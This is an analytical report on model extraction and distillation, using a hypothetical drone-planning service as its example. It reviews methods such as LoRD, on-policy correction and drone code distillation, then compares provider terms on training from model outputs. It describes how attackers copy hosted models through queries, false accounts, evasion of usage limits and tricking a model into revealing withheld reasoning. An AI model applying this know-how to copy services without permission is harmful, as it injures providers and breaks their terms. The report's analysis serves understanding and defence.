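Longer text also dilutes the training signal from the actions. When the teacher corrected a student's mistakes in its own style, the action tokens accounted for only a few percent of the loss, so the student was trained mostly on the teacher's wording.

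### Locality Reinforced Distillation

After a hosted model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further in a step called alignment. People compare its answers, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *“Yes, My LoRD.” Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* that plain imitation fits such models poorly, because it raises the probability of the target's answers but never shows the substitute a worse answer to avoid. They say that with few queries, the substitute may memorise the answers it has seen and do badly on new requests.

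Liang and colleagues argue that imitation needs samples from the whole space of possible answers to each request, which contains *V*ᴺ answers if the vocabulary has *V* tokens and an answer has *N*. This overstates the problem, because a pretrained model generalises from similar examples, so an attacker doesn't need every possible text. They also prove that imitation and their own method reach the same result once the loss falls to zero. Any advantage of their method must therefore come from learning faster from a limited number of queries.

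Their method, Locality Reinforced Distillation (LoRD), has the substitute produce its own good and bad examples:

1. For a request *x*, the substitute writes two answers.
2. The software compares the probability of each answer under the previous and the current version of the substitute.
3. The answer whose probability rose more becomes the positive example *y*⁺, and the other becomes the negative example *y*⁻.
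4. If neither the probability of *y*⁺ nor its increase passes a set threshold, the target's answer *y*_M takes its place.

The idea is that training towards *y*_M also raises the probability of similar answers. Suppose one of the substitute's plans flies around the no-fly zone with a 5 m margin and the other flies through it. If recent training has made the detour more likely, the detour becomes *y*⁺, even though the target never wrote it. The loss is:

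*L*LoRD = Σₓ σ( log[*p*(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*)] + clip(log[*p*(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *p*(*y*_M | *x*)]) )

The first term pushes the positive and negative examples apart. The second keeps the substitute close to the target, and clip limits the size of this term. The function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The attacker can reuse one answer from the target for many rounds of training without further queries.

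In the experiments, the target was GPT-3.5-turbo and the substitute was Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics, the target answered 82.8% correctly and the untrained substitute 62.2%. After 64 queries, the substitute reached 76.0% with imitation and 78.5% with LoRD. In Finnish-to-English translation with 16 queries, the substitute's BLEU-4 score, a measure of overlap with a human translation, rose from 0.085 to 0.173 with imitation and to 0.196 with LoRD, compared with 0.252 for the target.

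LoRD and imitation did not differ statistically on summarisation. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, LoRD scored 40.8%, imitation 38.1% and the untrained model 39.1%, and these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Where training did raise scores, imitation accounted for most of the gain, such as 13.8 of the 16.3 points on PIQA. None of the tests involved drone plans. The nearest was the generation of structured text, which Liang and colleagues place among the tasks that a substitute learns well from the target.

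In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) also train the student on its own answers. A second model learns to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and the student is rewarded when its answers are classified as the teacher's. A student with 14 billion parameters performed comparably to GPT-5-Chat on a set of chat requests, as scored by another language model. This is weak evidence that the method works for planning, because a plan can read well and still contain a single wrong coordinate that makes it fail.

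### Errors that build up over a mission

All these losses treat the input as given, which suits a service that returns the whole mission at once. But over a trajectory, the substitute's mistakes can compound, as the previous section explained. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* that a language model's earlier thoughts and actions are part of its input at each new step, so mistakes can also compound through the text. On programming tasks, they found that the trajectories of students and teachers drifted further apart as the task went on.

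*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why the loss can grow with the square of the mission's length. Suppose the student errs with probability ε at each step and is completely lost after its first error. In a mission of *H* steps, the expected number of lost steps is:

Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹(*H* − *t* + 1) ≈ ε*H*²/2, when ε*H* is small

With ε = 0.02 and *H* = 25, the exact sum is 5.6 lost steps. If each error affected only its own step, the expected number would be 0.5.

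If the substitute gets each step right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it gets all 25 steps of a mission right with probability 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how long missions can be at a given success rate. The rate falls to *s* after about ln *s* / ln *p* steps, where *p* is the accuracy per step. Half the missions fail by about step 34 at 98% accuracy and by about step 69 at 99%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of mission that the substitute can fly.

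The 60% is a rough guide, because real missions break the assumptions in several ways:

- **Steps differ in difficulty.** *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, found errors concentrated on a few hard steps. If 24 steps never fail and one fails half the time, average accuracy is still 98%, but only 50% of missions succeed.
- **Failures cluster.** Strong wind can spoil many steps of the same flight. If all the errors fell in 2% of missions, the other 98% would succeed.
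- **Accuracy changes during the mission.** Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list. Nearly all the models got the first step right, yet even the best in one experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering did not.
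- **Some errors are harmless or reversible.** A drone that hovers for a moment too long loses a little battery, and one that drifts 2 m off course can steer back.

There is also a theoretical reply to the quadratic growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) considers a teacher that always takes the same action in the same situation. For a student trained with the text loss above, with actions in place of tokens, it proves this bound:

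*D*² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / *n*

*D* is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the student's whole missions differ from the teacher's. *n* is the number of recorded missions, |Π| is the number of policies the student could learn, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The mission length *H* doesn't appear, although the 2020 paper proves that no algorithm can avoid *H*² without further assumptions, even one that can query the teacher during training. The two results are compatible because |Π| grows with mission length for a student that needs a separate rule for every step, while a language model uses the same weights throughout. The 2024 bound also requires that the student can represent the teacher's policy, which a small onboard model may be unable to do.

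### Training on the student's own mistakes

DAgger reduces compounding error by collecting the teacher's answers for situations the student reaches. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes its usual form, in which teacher and student share control during data collection. According to Lauffer and colleagues, DAgger has a practical drawback for language models because it records one teacher action at a time, so nobody can check whether the task would have succeeded after that action.

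An alternative to training on complete teacher runs is to have the student start a task and the teacher take over at a randomly chosen turn and finish it. The student then trains only on the teacher's part of runs whose final code passes the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, this beat training on complete teacher runs by a relative 14% for a student with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion.

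The larger student fixed 40.0% of the bugs. An earlier model of the same size scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it but 40.2% in its developers' own test, so the test set-up alone can shift a score by several points. Ishmam and Marino also tried a version of the takeover method. It did worse than imitation for one of their students, about the same for another and better for the third.

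Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, leave more of the task to the student. The student completes an attempt, the teacher corrects only the earliest error, and the student continues from there. If it fails again, the teacher corrects the next error, up to five times. Lyu and colleagues give an upper limit on the extra errors of ε*H*(*H* − 1)/2 for plain imitation and ε*H* for their method. With ε = 0.02 and *H* = 25, these limits are 6 and 0.5. Using the same ε for both favours their method, because the second ε is the error rate in situations the student itself reaches, where it may well be higher. They describe the ε*H* limit as conditional and say the method doesn't eliminate compounding error.

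Training then continues with reinforcement learning, which starts from the point just before the student's original error. The student receives a large reward for a correct final answer, 0.5 for reproducing the teacher's correction, and 0.1 for a well-formed step that avoids the original error.

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, work with recorded trajectories and need no new ones. The usual practice is to discard every failed run, which in their source data meant 61% of the total. They had Claude 4 Sonnet label each step of the failed runs and gave it a weight *w*:

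*L* = −Σₜ *w*ₜ log *p*(*a*ₜ | everything before step *t*)

Harmful steps have weight 0 in the training loss, and all other steps have weight 1. A harmful step stays in the student's input, so the student can learn how the teacher recovered without learning to repeat the mistake. For example, if the teacher sent a drone off before it had finished climbing, that step would stay in the input, but the student would train only on what the teacher did next.

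The labels were poor. They agreed with human labels on 58.6% of steps and identified only 28% of the harmful ones. Even so, the method fixed 32.2% of bugs, compared with 30.9% when the team discarded the failed runs, a small but statistically significant difference.

Ishmam and Marino's method, WebKD, is the closest of these to extraction, because its teacher, GPT-5.5, was a closed model that returned only text. GPT-5.5 found the first mistake in each failed attempt and rewrote every step from there on, imitating the style of examples of the student's writing. The 4-billion-parameter student completed 41.1% of tasks when trained on corrections in its own style, compared with 33.0% when the same corrections were in GPT-5.5's style.

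| Method | Test | Plain imitation | With the method | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, corrections only | Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 43.0 | 46.1 | 51.1 |
| Lyu and colleagues, with reinforcement learning | Same | 43.0 | 52.3 | 51.1 |
| Slinko and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, % fixed | 28.5 | 32.2 | Not given |
| Ishmam and Marino, smallest Qwen student | TimeWarp, % of web tasks completed | 29.8 | 41.1 | 70.9 |

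The student that outperformed its teacher did so only after reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct answers. For a drone planner, a simulator could provide that reward without any queries to the target. The substitute might then become more accurate at its task but lose fidelity to the target.

A specialised planning service would also limit which of these methods an attacker could use. A general chat model will read a failed mission and point out the first error. A service that accepts only an instruction and the drone's state might not, although it could still supply the next action, as DAgger requires. WebKD also has to recreate each web page exactly by replaying the student's actions. Recreating a drone's state this way is possible in a simulator, but not with a real drone in gusting wind. On live websites, where conditions also change, every method that Ishmam and Marino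 tested completed fewer than 8% of tasks.

### Three tests of a copy

Exact match is the share of test missions for which the substitute and the target return the same text, usually after the tester removes differences in spacing. It takes little compute and is very strict. A substitute that renames `x, y` to `east, north` throughout the field plan fails, even though the drone would fly the same route.

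Two plans are functionally equivalent if they send the drone the same commands in every situation it might meet. Testers can try only some situations, so they measure agreement on a sample. If the substitute's plan checks for a battery level `< 30` where the target's plan has `<= 30`, the plans differ only when the battery reads exactly 30% at a corner. A test that always starts with a full battery would probably miss this. Testers must also decide whether a corner at 61 m counts as equal to one at 60 m. Programs in restricted languages such as MiniSpec are easier to compare than Python programs because their loops always end.

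Simulated mission success asks whether the substitute's plan works. For the farm, a successful flight might have to cover the whole edge, stay out of the no-fly zone, hold 20 m and turn back by 30% battery. This test measures task accuracy and needs no answers from the target. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, define an agent's competence in a similar way, as its expected score over a range of tasks with a fixed budget:

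Competence = E[*u*(*q*, τ)]

Here *q* is a task, τ is the record of what the agent did (not a temperature), and *u* scores the result. The agent is the model and the software around it. If the target runs with its plan checker and the substitute has none, the comparison reflects the checker as well as the two models.

Researchers define "fidelity" differently, so published scores need to be compared carefully. Liang and colleagues divide the substitute's total score by the target's. For LoRD's result on PIQA, this gives 0.785 / 0.828, or about 95%. The ratio compares how often each model was right but doesn't measure how often they gave the same answer.

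Chance can also create a gap between the substitute's score and the target's. Slinko and colleagues found that two test runs of the same model could differ by up to 4.8 percentage points. If a substitute completes 90% of its missions and the target 93%, a tester would need to fly about 700 simulated missions with each before the gap reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

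## What experiments on drone control code have shown

The drone experiments build on a study of ordinary program code. In *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) copied three coding skills from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI has since retired. They used its answers to train two small open models, CodeT5 (220 million parameters) and CodeBERT (125 million). Training took an average of 5 hours and 23 minutes on a machine with four data-centre GPUs.

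The three skills were writing Python from an English description, translating Java into C#, and summarising a piece of code in a sentence. The first is the closest to a drone planner's work. The researchers took their questions from public datasets and tested the copies on different datasets, which they assumed an attacker would not have.

The experiments compared three kinds of query. The first contained only an instruction and the question, and the second added a few worked examples. The third told the model to think step by step, and a follow-up query sent its reasoning back with a request for the final answer. Worked examples made the largest difference, raising the CodeT5 copy's score for Java to C# from 36 to 72 out of 100. Asking for reasoning gave the best result only for Python, where it beat worked examples by about one point. Two of the researchers read 150 of those Python responses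 and found meaningful reasoning in 13.

A filter then discarded summaries of unsuitable length and code that a parser could not read. It rejected 2% to 5% of the Python answers and 21% to 29% of the C# answers. The C# figure is a poor measure of the target's ability because the snippets were single functions taken from larger programs. The same parser rejected 17% of the test set's reference answers.

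| Skill | Queries | Target | CodeT5 copy | CodeBERT copy | CodeT5 trained on public answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Python | 2,000 | 27.51 | 24.84 | 18.61 | 11.53 |
| Java to C# | 10,000 | 69.15 | 72.19 | 68.58 | 27.21 |
| Code to English summary | 8,000 | 12.90 | 17.72 | 14.09 | 17.25 |

The code scores use CodeBLEU, which averages four measures of how closely an answer resembles a reference answer in wording, syntax and data flow. The summary scores use BLEU, which compares only wording. The last column shows a control for which Li and colleagues trained CodeT5 on an equal amount of public data, using the answers included in that data instead of the target's answers.

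For Python, the CodeT5 copy reached 90% of the target's score and more than doubled the control's, so the target's answers were clearly worth collecting. For summaries, training on the target's answers raised the score by less than half a point over training on the public answers. The copies that outscored the target were not necessarily better at the task. In one example, text-davinci-003 lost points for describing a function in 16 words when the reference summary was "Patch a resource".

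A small number of queries produced much of the gain. With 5% of the Python queries, about 100, the CodeT5 copy scored 42% above the control, compared with 115% when all 2,000 were used. The attack also worked on gpt-3.5-turbo, which cost a tenth as much to query as text-davinci-003 and yielded copies that scored about 93% as high.

None of these scores measures whether the code runs. If a copy of the farm planner wrote `get_battery() <= 3` where the target wrote `<= 30`, its CodeBLEU score would barely change, but the drone would keep flying until its battery was almost empty. Li and colleagues acknowledge that two programs that do the same thing can also receive a low score. Their results therefore measure neither task accuracy nor fidelity in the sense used for planners, since they compare both models with reference answers rather than with each other.

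The researchers came closest to testing whether the copy behaves like the target when they searched for inputs that mislead the target, text-davinci-003. They used the copy to find the most influential words in a program, then rewrote those words while preserving the program's meaning. For example, they replaced `x` with `x*x/x`, which has the same value unless `x` is 0. Of up to 90 rewritten programs, 9.5% made text-davinci-003 give a wrong summary in all three attempts. Two earlier methods that also preserved meaning found no such reliable failures. The result is an example of transfer, in which an input that makes the copy fail also makes the target fail, but it is based on fewer than ten programs.

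### From copied code to drone commands

Feng, Snoussi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model-based Multi-Task UAVs*, brought this approach to drones and kept the language of an attack. They call the hosted models "victims" and describe a "mimicry attack" that transfers the victims' abilities to CodeT5. Their aim was a model that could run on the aircraft and take instructions in ordinary language. The method has three stages:

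1. Copy abilities from the hosted models into CodeT5.
2. Train CodeT5 further on drone data, so that it specialises in drone control code.
3. Use CodeT5 as the teacher for a still smaller model that fits on a drone.

The victim models here are general language models, and the specialisation in drones comes from the second stage. An attacker copying a drone planning service would try to obtain both the general capability and the drone specialisation from the target.

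*Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (Feng, Snoussi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper posted in January 2026, describes the training data more closely. The researchers had ChatGPT generate pairs of commands and Python code for basic operations, such as flying, reading the drone's state and taking pictures. For object recognition, autonomous navigation and tracking, they used code written by developers. They trained CodeT5 on both sets and connected it to the AirSim simulator. They cite the work on text-davinci-003 and follow similar steps, but relied on the developers' code for the harder drone skills.

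The paper lists sensible criteria for judging the generated commands, including correct syntax and a comparison with commands written by hand. But it reports only three demonstrations, in which the system displays a camera image, reads the GPS data and moves the drone forward. It gives no success rate, number of commands tried or score for ChatGPT on the same commands, so no measurement supports its claim of "superior task execution efficiency".

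One of the three demonstrations even appears to contain a mistake. The user asks the drone to move forward 2 metres, and CodeT5 produces this line:

```
AirSim_client.moveByVelocityAsync(2, 0, 0, duration=2)
```

AirSim measures speed in metres per second, so the command requests 2 m/s for 2 seconds, or about 4 metres. The user approved it, and the system printed "Completed!". A parser would also accept the line, because its syntax is valid. CodeT5 either copied this confusion between speed and distance from ChatGPT's training pairs or introduced it. Only a test of both models on the same command could show which.

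Other drone experiments confirm that valid commands are not enough to complete a mission. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), small open models controlled a simulated drone running the PX4 flight software. One language model produced valid commands only 38% of the time and completed almost no missions, but even the best pairing of a language model with a vision model completed 40% of missions. Object recognition errors also contributed to the failures. There were too few flights to rank the better models reliably.

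### Speed and accuracy of distilled drone models

Another paper from January 2026, *Hybrid Distillation with CoT Guidance for Edge-Drone Control Code Generation* (Feng, Snoussi and colleagues, 2026), used a teacher whose weights anyone can download. The teacher, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, was used to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers built the training set from the documentation of eight drone software kits, the libraries that programs use to control a particular make or family of drone. Each example contains an instruction that requires three to five function calls, the teacher's reasoning and the finished code. The teacher also wrote arguments against wrong options so that the smaller models would learn why a plan fails.

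The training also matched the students' hidden states to the teacher's, which an outsider could not do with a hosted planner. The part of the method that uses the teacher's written reasoning and code would still work.

| Model | Tokens per second | Loading time (s) | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek teacher | 9.85 | 19.15 | 10.54 |
| Llama before distillation | 586.82 | 12.74 | 4.43 |
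| Llama after distillation | 595.6 | 2.39 | 4.3 |
| Qwen before distillation | 400.91 | 6.17 | 5.03 |
| Qwen after distillation | 400.93 | 1.71 | 5.08 |

The students are 41 to 60 times as fast as the teacher because they are small models. Feng and colleagues present this speed as a benefit of their method, but the students were almost exactly as fast before training, and distillation changes the values of a model's weights without changing their number. The shorter loading times probably have another cause too, such as a file already held in memory. The software set-up clearly affected the figures, since the Qwen model ran more slowly and used more memory than the Llama model despite being half its size.

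All these measurements come from a desktop computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card, which is much faster than a drone's own computer. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) reports that a model ran roughly 12 to 17 times slower on a drone computer than on a Mac, and that some of its answers differed even though the model file was the same. Three of four other models never answered a question on the drone computer. If the distilled Llama model slowed down by the same factor, it would produce 35 to 50 tokens per second. A 100-token plan would then take two to three seconds, which is acceptable before takeoff but slow for avoiding an obstacle.

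The reported accuracy is harder to interpret than the speed. The students predicted over 80% of tokens correctly, but this was measured on the training set, where a model can score well by memorising. High accuracy per token can also mean low accuracy per program. If errors were independent, a model with 80% accuracy would reproduce a 40-token program exactly about once in 7,500 attempts (0.8⁴⁰). The share of working programs could be far higher, because many wrong tokens are harmless, such as a different variable name. The paper doesn't report how many programs ran or how many missions succeeded. It also reports that the students could recognise instructions that a software kit does not support, but gives no count.

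### A robot planner trained on GPT-4o mini's output

The evidence is better for ground robots and robot arms. In *BTGenBot-2*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write behaviour trees, a plan format whose branches specify what the robot does next when an action succeeds or fails. They began with 570 trees from open-source robotics projects. GPT-4o mini, a small model hosted by OpenAI, wrote variants of these in two rounds, for a total of 5,204, and added a task description for each.

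The trained model succeeded on 47 of 52 simulated navigation and handling tasks (90.38%), and on 98.07% when the prompt included one worked example. Izzo and colleagues report that it outperformed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. These scores measure task success rather than resemblance to a reference text, and they make it plausible that a small model can learn robot planning in a restricted format from a hosted model's output.

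The experiment is still some way from a model extraction. GPT-4o mini, the teacher, had to keep the actions in the original trees, so much of the planning knowledge came from the engineers who wrote those trees. The main comparison is between the student and other hosted models, so it does not show how close the student came to its teacher. Software around the student also rejects malformed trees and requests new ones, which may account for part of the success.

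The experiment gives a rough idea of how many examples a planner might need. The student's BLEU score rose from 27 with 600 examples to 49 with 1,413, 68 with 3,791 and 75 with 5,204. The last 1,413 examples added only 7 points. The largest set is about a quarter of the 20,000 queries in the farm example, though farm plans also contain coordinates and safety margins that the student would have to calculate for each field.

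### A small drone model trained without a target planner

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between hosted and small models. In its benchmark, DroneCATS, a model receives the drone's camera image and chooses one action at a time. It can fly towards a point, turn, pause to think or declare that it has arrived. A flight succeeds only if the model declares arrival while the target is in view and close enough (within 5 m outdoors).

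Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best hosted model in the main simulation, succeeding in 64.4% of 160 flights. Cosmos3-Edge-2B, an open NVIDIA model with 2 billion parameters, succeeded in none. Park and colleagues raised its success rate to 31.2% by fine-tuning it. That is between the rates of two models that were not fine-tuned, one with 9 billion parameters (21.2%) and one with 27 billion (39.4%).

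The researchers took training images with known distances from three public datasets. GPT-5.5, a hosted model, named objects in the images and marked their positions. Simple rules then supplied the correct actions, so the training did not copy the flying of a target planner or any other model. For instance, the label was "finished" if the target was within 5 m, looked large enough and reached the lower third of the picture.

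Much of the small model's improvement came from learning when to stop. Before training, it came close enough to the target in 26.2% of flights but never declared arrival. After training, it came close enough in 32.5% and succeeded in 31.2%. In a separate test, also showing the model the camera images from its last five steps raised its success rate to 43.8%. The same change lowered Gemini's success rate to 48.8%.

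| Test | Flights per model | Fine-tuned 2B model | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulator (AirSim) | 160 | 31.2% | 64.4% |
| Second simulator (Isaac Sim) | 28 | 18% | 75% |
| Real drone | 20 | 55% | 45% |
| Commanding four simulated drones | 30 | 3.3% | 93.3% |

In real flight, the small model led Gemini by 11 successes to 9. With a moving target, it succeeded in five of ten flights and Gemini in none. With stationary targets, Gemini led by nine to six. Speed probably explains the small model's lead, because it needed 0.6 seconds per step in the main simulation and Gemini needed 3.5, and the radio link added further delay on the real drone.

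Results from the second simulator support this explanation. That simulator ran about eleven times slower than real time, so a target hardly moved while a hosted model computed its answer. Without its speed advantage, the small model fell to 18% and Gemini rose to 75%. The images and the scene also differed from those in the main simulator, so speed may not account for the whole change.

When the models commanded four drones, they wrote orders for other models that did the flying. The fine-tuned model succeeded in one mission out of 30, down from ten before training. It typically sent a single order to the whole fleet, although the tasks required the drones to split up. Its score on IFEval, a test of following written instructions, also fell from 68.4 to 55.6. The training seems to have improved one skill at the expense of others, even though nine-tenths of the training mixture was general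 instruction data.

The same fine-tuned model did much better as a pilot directed by Gemini. The fleet found the car with the right number plate in 90% of missions with fine-tuned pilots, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. An operator could therefore keep a hosted model to divide up the work and use small models to fly the drones.

These results offer an alternative to extraction for someone who wants a small model to pilot a drone. Rules can label the right action when it depends on measurable facts, such as the distance to a car. Writing a rule for how four drones should share a search is much harder. If extraction has an advantage, it is more likely to be in this kind of planning, where the attacker has no easy way to get correct answers.

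### Which abilities seem copyable

The evidence that extraction works is strongest for translating a short instruction into a known function call or a restricted plan format. CodeT5 learned much of text-davinci-003's Python style from 2,000 answers, and the behaviour-tree model completed most of its tasks after training on about 5,000 examples. A substitute for the farm service's model would probably soon learn to begin with `takeoff`, use valid function names and finish with `return_home`.

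It is less clear whether a substitute would learn to route a drone around a no-fly zone in a location it had not seen in training. A model can copy the format of a plan and still get the numbers wrong, as the 2-metre command shows. The DroneCATS result for missions with several drones is discouraging, but that model was trained only on single-drone actions. A substitute trained on thousands of orders from a good commander might do better, but none of these experiments tested this.

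None of these studies trained a substitute on a hosted drone planner's answers and then flew both on the same new missions. Such a test would measure task accuracy, fidelity, and how often two runs of the target agree. It would also need a control like the one in the text-davinci-003 study, in which the same small model is trained on the same requests but with answers from another source, such as an ordinary route-planning program.

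The equipment for such a test exists. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes simulated missions with 22 hosted and local models, in which flight evidence, not the model's own report, determines success. If a substitute clearly beat the control, the target's answers would have supplied planning ability that the attacker could not easily get elsewhere. If the two performed equally well, the queries would have been unnecessary, as with the code summaries.

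## How permitted distillation differs from extraction

Suppose the provider of the farm service trains a small onboard model on 20,000 of its own planner's answers. A rival collects the same 20,000 answers through false accounts and runs the same training software with the same settings. The two models could end up with identical weights, in which case an engineer could not tell from examining them which one the provider had made.

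The difference therefore lies outside the training step, in who permitted the training, how the student's maker got access to the teacher, what the student is for, and what its maker took. Permission matters most, since extraction here means copying without it. The US think tank SCSP, in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, also calls authorization the key distinction. But providers usually grant access with conditions on accounts, purposes and material, rather than giving a plain yes or no. Often the only way to tell whether someone had permission is therefore to check the other three points.

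The training method is at most weak evidence of whether distillation was permitted. Matching hidden states suggests that the developer had the teacher's weights, but training on text alone doesn't indicate either way, because licensed customers do that too.

### What providers allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both assign ownership of outputs to the customer but restrict which models the customer may train on them. In its business agreement of May 2025, OpenAI forbids customers to use output to develop "artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", with two exceptions. Customers may train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute those models, and they may fine-tune the models that OpenAI offers for that purpose.

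The same agreement prohibits "model extraction or stealing attacks" as a form of reverse engineering. The definition also mentions other attempts to discover source code or "underlying components", so it is unclear whether it covers a student model that imitates a planner's behaviour without revealing either.

Individual ChatGPT users accept a separate contract, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which repeats the rule on competing models and adds a ban on extracting output automatically. A team that ran a script against the ChatGPT website would break the extraction ban whatever it did with the answers, although sending the same questions by script through the programming interface is ordinary business use.

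Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may not use Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. They also may not "duplicate the Services" or help anyone else do so. Anthropic's guidance to customers, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, is harder to follow. It first bans training models in general without written permission, then allows models that don't compete with Anthropic's, such as summarisation and search tools. Its list of prohibited uses includes "Using Outputs as training targets for models", although developers usually train a summarisation tool on a larger model's output in this way. Neither the permitted examples nor the prohibited uses include a drone planner.

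Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) contain a similar ban on models that "compete with the Services", and another on attempts to "extract or replicate any component". Two of Google's other rules affect drones more directly:

- Customers must not use its robotics models for safety-critical work, and Google gives transportation as an example.
- Customers must not train on Google Maps data, even for a model that competes with nothing. If a planner used Google's map feature to locate a barn, its operator would have to remove the map data before training on the answer.

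Drone-software companies also write their own terms. FlytBase's *AI Data Use Policy* claims ownership of the company's "models, algorithms, prompts, pipelines" and agent frameworks, while customers own their content. Its *Terms of Service* define that content broadly enough to include mission data and prompts, whether the customer submitted them or the service generated them. This definition might well cover a flight plan, but owning the plan would not settle whether the customer may train a planner on it, as with OpenAI.

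FlytBase also reserves the right to use other companies' AI. A farm's plan could then come from a general model whose developer has set its own conditions, which the farm may never have read.

Terms also change. In March 2023, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from using the covered services to "develop machine learning models or related technology", whether or not the result competed with Google. That month, OpenAI (2023) prohibited only developing competing models. By August, OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) contained the exceptions for classifiers and fine-tuning.

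Judging whether an early drone experiment complied with the provider's terms requires knowing which provider and type of account the team used, when it collected the answers, and whether a small model such as CodeT5 competed with the provider's products. The words "victim" and "attack" in the early papers don't show whether an experiment complied, because researchers also use them for experiments on their own models.

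### Five students compared

| Student | Permission | Access | Purpose | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's compressed planner | Its own, if it owns the teacher | Direct | Its own product | Anything, including hidden states |
| Customer's model, made with a licensed feature | In the contract | Ordinary account | The customer's own tasks | Output text |
| Student of an open-weight teacher | In the licence | Download | Whatever the licence allows | Anything |
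| Drone model trained on a chatbot's answers | Often unclear | Ordinary account | A narrow drone task | Output text |
| Competitor's copy | None | False accounts | A rival product | Output text, perhaps reasoning traces |

**A provider compressing its own planner** is the simplest case if the provider trained the planner itself. But many planning services may consist of a hidden prompt, a plan checker and a general model rented from another company. Such a provider owns the prompt and the checker but not the model. If it trained an onboard model on the planner's answers, it would be distilling the general model and would need permission from that model's developer, like any other customer.

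**A customer using a licensed feature** has clear permission but gets a limited product. OpenAI's exception covers fine-tuning the models that OpenAI provides. The farm could use a large model's plans to improve a smaller, cheaper one, which would reduce the bill and perhaps the delay. But the smaller model would normally stay on OpenAI's servers, so a drone that has lost its link couldn't use it.

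**A team with an open-weight teacher** needs no account. It can record probabilities and hidden states as well as text, as Feng and colleagues did when they distilled DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for drone control. Open weights can still come with conditions. DeepSeek's 2023 model licence, which it has used for its Coder models, defines a student trained on the model's output as a derivative and prohibits "military use in any way". The licence would therefore allow a farm to fly drones with such a student but not an army, even if both had obtained the teacher lawfully.

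Licences also differ between versions of the same model. Meta's licence for Llama 3 prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models. Three months later, Meta allowed this for Llama 3.1, provided that the name of any student model released to others begins with "Llama".

**A team that trains a drone model on a chatbot's answers** is in the least certain position of the five, because it depends on how broadly "compete" is read. On a narrow reading, a model that can only arrange ten drone functions into a survey flight takes no business from a general chatbot. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models that write code, and people already use those models to fly drones, so a broad reading would count every mission planned on board as a lost sale. The narrow reading seems more natural to me if the student model does nothing else, but a provider deciding whether to suspend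 an account may prefer the broad one. A careful team would ask for written permission or choose an open-weight teacher.

The answer changes if the teacher is itself a drone planning service. The same ten-function student would then replace the service almost exactly.

A competitor that uses false accounts breaks OpenAI's rules before it trains anything, because OpenAI requires accurate account information. Trading access keys and evading usage limits are also breaches, whether or not the student model ever flies a drone. A competitor with one honest account would avoid these breaches but still violate the rule on competing models. Extraction therefore doesn't require covert access, though covert access makes it worse and much easier to recognise.

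A provider means to hand over plans, but it may choose to withhold the model's reasoning traces. An attacker who tricks the model into printing withheld traces takes material that the provider never agreed to share.

### Purchased transcripts

A developer can also buy recorded conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes purchases of logs from third-party services with genuine users. The model provider sees only ordinary traffic, because the conversations are ordinary use when they take place.

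The buyer of the logs has no permission from the provider but, unlike the seller, may not have promised the provider anything. Anthropic's ban on supporting a third party's attempt to train a competing model could apply to a seller who knows what the logs are for, but it is harder to apply to one who sells them for market research.

It also matters whether the buyer arranged the conversations. A buyer that paid a reseller to run 20,000 invented missions through a planner carried out extraction indirectly, because the reseller was acting as its agent. Training on old logs bought from farms that had generated them for their own purposes fits the definition of extraction less well, because nobody queried the planner in order to copy it, though the training may still be unauthorised.

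Drone logs contain the positions of fields, buildings and no-fly zones, and perhaps the times when a site is under observation. Under terms like FlytBase's, this content belongs to the customer, so a company that resold farms' logs would need the farms' agreement as well as the model provider's.

### Outputs already published online

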